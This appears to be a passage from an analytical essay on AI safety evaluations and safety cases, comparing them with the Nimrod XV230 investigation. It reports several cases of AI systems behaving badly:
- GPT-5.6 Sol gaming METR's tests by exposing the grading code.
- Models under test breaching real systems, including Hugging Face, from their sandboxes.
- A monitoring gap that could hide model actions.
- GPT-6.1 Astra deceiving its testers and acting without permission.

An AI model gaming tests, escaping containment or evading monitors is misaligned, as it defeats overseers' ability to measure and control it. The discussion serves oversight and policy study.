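The finding also supports several others. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds because it is no more capable than Opus 5.5. It cleared Haiku 5.5 in a similar way, and checked that model's biological and chemical skills only with automated tests. OpenAI likewise treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computing power per answer, but it tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra power could matter. Both companies are using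 read-across, so if the judgement about Mythos 5.1 is wrong, the judgements about the three later Claude models lose much of their support.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without safeguards. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than those for earlier models.

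The definition of the threshold had also changed shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' published terms, the older wording concerned assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. It may have been one, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers looks closer to the older description than to the newer one. Drug regulators avoid this kind of doubt by fixing the margin before the data come in.

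Anthropic's conclusion about automated research is easier to assess because it gives both a score and a threshold. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and the company thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85%. Outsiders can dispute the 85% figure, but they can also track how close later models come to it. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists METR among the outside evaluators who tested the model before release, and Anthropic says METR's findings were consistent with its own.

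Other autonomy tests no longer provide such a distance. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts the logic of clearing one model by comparing it with a stronger one. But he complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning that models already score near the maximum, so the company has to rely on its impressions.

### Three scores for one model

Even when a test leaves room for higher scores, the result can depend on how the testers score it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on more than a hundred software tasks, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed how METR would check the final answer.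 In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected result.

METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

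The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data from several of the longest tasks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is fair when ranking models by honest work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, scored this way, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This scoring method is the least cautious choice for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because it produces the lowest estimate of what the model can do. A model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. In a test of hacking skill, breaking into the tester's own files would be some evidence of that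 skill. The cleanest remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, but testers often lack the time before a release.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends mostly on what METR already believed about models of this kind, just as an engineer who infers a million hours of reliability from a thousand-hour test relies mostly on prior beliefs.

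METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. It says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. Readers therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How quickly the claims expire

A finding that AI models cannot do something may hold for only weeks, whereas a toxicologist who finds that a chemical does not cause cancer in rats can expect the finding to hold in ten years. The AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of them on average. In April the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim based on the Opus 4.6 result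 that AI models could not complete such an attack would have been out of date in about two months.

A model that completes only half the steps may still be close to completing the whole attack, because success in a long chain can rise very suddenly. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it would complete about 19%, and at 98% about 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can be stuck on one hard step until a single improvement gets it through. Testing with too few attempts can also miss a capability. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who stopped at three could easily have missed what Mythos Preview could do.

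Time horizons have grown quickly too. In late 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The lowest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, about seven months later, is more than four times as long.

A claim can also become outdated without any change in the model. In July 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk of harmful unintended behaviour by Claude Opus 5 as very low. In August, although Opus 5 had not changed, Anthropic raised its general estimate of this risk to low. Newly disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, because they showed that models could behave in ways it had not expected.

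Such claims may last a little longer if they state in advance what they cover, as METR's earlier reports suggest. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating without human control. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR then had to answer the narrower question of whether the new model was such an increment. It found no change that mattered to these risks in the model's design, its training incentives or what it was able to do in the world. But a series of small changes can add up to a large one, so at some point somebody has to test their combined effect.

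Clymer and colleagues expect developers to keep testing a model after release, and to withdraw it if new scaffolding makes it dangerous. A developer that has published the model's parameters cannot withdraw it, so its claim has to remain true even when people use methods nobody has invented yet.

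## Safety cases that combine several kinds of evidence

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument needs other reasons to call it safe. The developer might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch anyone misusing it, or that it runs on computers without internet access. Each reason needs its own kind of evidence, and someone has to show that the reasons together are enough. Engineers in older industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

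### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain has required them from offshore oil and gas operators since 1992. That rule followed the fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case starts from one claim about the whole system, such as "this aircraft is acceptably safe for maritime patrol". The author divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test report, a calculation or an inspection record. The author also has to explain why the evidence supports each claim. Suppose the claim is that leaking fuel won't start a fire, and the evidence is a year of ground inspections that found no leaks. The inspections give the claim little support unless the argument also accounts for joints that may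 leak only in flight.

In a safety case, the applicant chooses the tests and has to explain why they cover the ways this particular system could do harm, instead of just passing a list of tests the regulator chose in advance. This suits a new technology, for which nobody has a reliable checklist yet. It also makes it easier for an applicant to leave out awkward questions, so the choice of reviewer matters a lot.

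The first reader of a safety case is usually a risk owner inside the organisation, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk and is accountable for that decision. An independent assessor may check the reasoning. In industries such as nuclear power, the regulator can refuse permission if it finds the case unpersuasive. British regulators expect the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning the owner must keep reducing it until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

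The engineers also keep a hazard log, a list of what could go wrong, what they have done about each hazard and whether they consider it closed. They must maintain the log and the safety case until the system is scrapped, because a modification or an accident can show that an old assumption is false.

### How doubts add up

Suppose the claim that an aircraft is safe depends on three smaller ones: that leaking fuel will not start a fire, that the structure will not break, and that the controls will keep working. All three have to be true. If a reader is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, the reader should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, sure of the whole. Longer arguments do worse:

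| Number of claims, all needed | Each 90% certain | Each 95% certain | Each 99% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |

A reader can therefore find every chapter of a safety case convincing and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. If there were a 14% chance that an aircraft's safety case was unsound, and one in a hundred aircraft with unsound cases crashed because of the flaw, the risk of such a crash would be about 1 in 700 by Ord and colleagues' formula.

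Whether the doubts are related hardly matters when a safety case needs every claim to be true. With three claims at 95%, the confidence that all three are true lies between 85% and 95%. It matters much more for layers of protection, where the harm happens only if every layer fails. Anyone who relies on several layers therefore has to supply evidence about shared causes of failure, as the maker of an aircraft with two sensors does.

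The list of claims may also be incomplete. A reader who is only 95% sure that nothing matters besides fire, structure and controls should be about 81% sure of the whole safety case, and more tests of the structure will not reduce the doubt about whether the list is complete.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 men on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped and reached an exposed part of a pipe carrying very hot air, in a bay next to a fuel tank. The bay had no fire detector or extinguisher.

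The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had done most of the work in the preceding years. A Ministry of Defence project team had managed and completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

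BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note that someone should do further work. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave its customer the impression in 2004 that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ supported the sign-off although its staff had not read BAE's reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the open hazards itself. It accepted the risk of a fire in the bay where the fatal fire later occurred as tolerable because it judged a fuel leak there improbable, although Nimrods had been leaking fuel for years.

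Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. The people involved thought they already knew what the safety case would conclude, so they treated it as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than they assumed. If 30 aircraft had each flown 500 hours a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 1 in 150,000 flight hours. The RAF had also added mid-air refuelling in 1982, for the Falklands War, so the early years of the record came from aircraft without one of the features that contributed to the fire.

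The independent adviser, QinetiQ, should have been a second layer of protection, but its approval added nothing if its staff had not read the work. A log with open items is better than no log, because the risk owner can use it to see where to look. In this case, the owner could have seen from the log that most of the analysis was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave recommended clear personal responsibility for safety decisions and a new authority for military airworthiness, which opened in 2010. He kept the safety case but wanted it to be short, easy to follow, proportionate to the risk, and written mainly by people who knew the aircraft rather than by consultants. He also wanted to rename it a "risk case" so that its writers would start by looking for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

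The worry behind the new name is sound, though a new name alone would probably have achieved little. Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 separately written programs with John Knight, has argued that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

### Safety cases for AI models

In 2024 several groups proposed that AI developers should write safety cases. Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it could cause the harm but would not try to, and that an AI adviser that has earned people's trust judges it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Anthropic published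 sketches of possible arguments that year and warned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages, which is hard to reconcile with Haddon-Cave's wish for short ones.

AI developers test models for dangerous skills in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep a model away from real systems. They had assumed that this isolation would hold, so that nothing a model did in a test could hurt anyone outside. That assumption turned out to be false in the summer of 2026. In July a model under test at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.

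OpenAI's false belief that its evaluations were isolated may have weakened its monitoring as well as its containment. Until then, it had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It may have watched evaluations less closely because it thought they were isolated.

Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached outside systems, but not why it attacked them. In a safety case, the claim that a model is contained would be separate from the claim that it behaves safely. The incidents disproved the first claim and cast doubt on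 the second, though a model might have mistaken a real target for part of the exercise.

In August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring to cover more of its models' tool use. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour, and a safety case that relied on this monitoring would need evidence of how much damage the model could do in that time.

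### A safety case before a training run

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering frontier training runs. Among other things, it wants developers to:

- check training data and grading, so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits at which training has to stop
- attack their own sandboxes, and keep records that a model cannot alter
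- write down dissenting views, and get approval from senior leaders

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and not what happens when staff or customers use the finished model.

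In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that fully using the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count any forbidden action a model attempts as an incident, even if a safeguard prevents it. That would make the evidence much better, because a company that records only successful escapes can't tell from its records whether a sandbox stopped 50 attempts or no model ever tried to leave it.

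In November OpenAI went further in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), saying that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it and again before release. OpenAI now relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. It also said that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. But the reviews are internal, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation oversees some of them, so OpenAI acts as applicant, assessor and risk owner.

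### What outside reviewers disputed

Anthropic's risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed, are the closest thing to an AI safety case that outsiders have examined. The first, in 2025, dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw both the public and confidential text and agreed with the conclusion. It also pointed out that checking a developer's argument is different from investigating the risk independently. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of dangers can easily miss dangers that the developer overlooked.

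In March 2026 METR (2026) wrote two reviews of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the February version and one of a revision that it expected Anthropic to publish. METR also assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public text, considering how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages were material. This check is useful because readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the removed text contains a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument.

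METR had specific objections to Anthropic's argument about automated research. As METR summarised it, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR replied that its own earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, and that the faster pace could itself add to the risk.

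Six months later METR reported that something like this was happening. After spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". These findings show that a gap a reviewer had identified in the spring concerned something real, though they don't show that the models were dangerous.

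Readers cannot check the whole of METR's case either. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That concern is legitimate, but a regulator with a legal right to the files could check them without publishing them.

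METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's safeguards directly. In October they reported several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have hidden some of the models' actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. In a hazard log, these weaknesses should stay open until someone other than their owner has checked the fixes.

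METR's work compares well with QinetiQ's on the Nimrod, since METR reads the documents and publishes its disagreements. It accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free access to their models. But it has no power to block a model's release, so a company can publish a critical review and release the model anyway.

### The form without the rigour

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the engineering field that developed safety cases, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the method's name and prestige but left out most of its substance. According to Feakins and colleagues, these researchers reason that safety cases should work for AI because they have worked in dangerous industries. If the AI version leaves out the techniques those industries use, the method's success there does not support the claim that it should work for AI.

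Their main complaint is that most AI proposals concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that the tests found nothing bad enough to stop the release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made decisions to reduce the danger from the first design onwards, not because test engines did not fail. Firing birds into the engine is only one of many later checks. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

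They also find mistakes in the arguments. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, a claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough. They also object to definitions of harm that begin at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A model that pursues the wrong goal has the same fault whether it ruins one company or a whole economy, and engineers would want to log the smaller case too.

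Some of this criticism is weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers weigh a developer's safety case against a "risk case", an argument that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the defence ministry rejected them. The history is fair, but Haddon-Cave was proposing a new name and attitude for a single document, while Clymer and colleagues want two opposing documents. Ord and colleagues recommended much the same for physics experiments. For example, a person assigned to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous could have started with the hazards that were still open.

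Feakins and colleagues' alternative is also only a sketch. They outline an argument that a model will not lead to a catastrophe, covering weapons and deception by the model, and divide the controls into those applied during development, at release and afterwards. For deception, they mention a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might then accept the remainder as residual risk. But a model that schemes in 1% of situations will scheme about ten times in 1,000 situations. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do on those ten occasions, which they don't discuss.

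The British test of reasonable practicability does not settle the hardest question either, which is how much risk of catastrophe society will accept. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the harm would appear to be infinite. They say the test eases the problem by letting a risk owner stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so somebody would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. For an AI model, that decision now falls to the risk owner, the company that profits from the model.

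### High assurance on a short schedule

Some AI safety researchers expect that even companies that adopt every good engineering practice will be unable to make a high-assurance safety case for models that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Such a case would have to show that the chance of a global catastrophe is well below 1%. The researchers argue that if these models arrive within a few years, nobody will have the evidence in time.

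The case would have to show that the best-equipped government hackers could not steal the model, and that nobody inside the company could use it to seize power. It would also have to address scheming, in which a model hides its own goals from its developers. A scheming model would behave well if it suspected it was being tested, so good behaviour in tests is limited evidence against scheming. Suppose favourable results had brought the probability of scheming down to 3%, and the company wanted a total risk of no more than 0.25%. Even if there were no other dangers, the company would have to show that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe with at least eleven out of twelve scheming models, and it might be unable to show this even if the model were safe.

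The sceptics also doubt that a company would stop if it could not make the safety case, because it might have to wait for years while competitors carried on. Its managers would probably decide that a careful company does more good by continuing to compete, and some of the sceptics think the managers could be right.

Feakins and colleagues report that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development, so his complaint applies to the AI version of safety cases and not to the method itself. This reply addresses the worry about rubber-stamping, but not the prediction that the evidence will be unobtainable.

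Events in 2026 count somewhat against the prediction about behaviour. OpenAI paused training, and in September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without asking permission. But the pauses were short, training of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. The cancellation of one release therefore doesn't show that a company would accept a delay of several years.

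Companies would find it easier to stop if their competitors had to stop too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They did not say how the standards would be enforced. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

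A less ambitious option is for companies to publish their best estimate of the risk, even when it is too high to count as a safety case. An honest report that put the chance of catastrophe at 5% would be easier to write than a proof that it was below 0.25%. No aviation regulator would certify an aircraft with a risk that high, but a government deciding whether to intervene would learn more from that report than from a weak argument that the model was safe.
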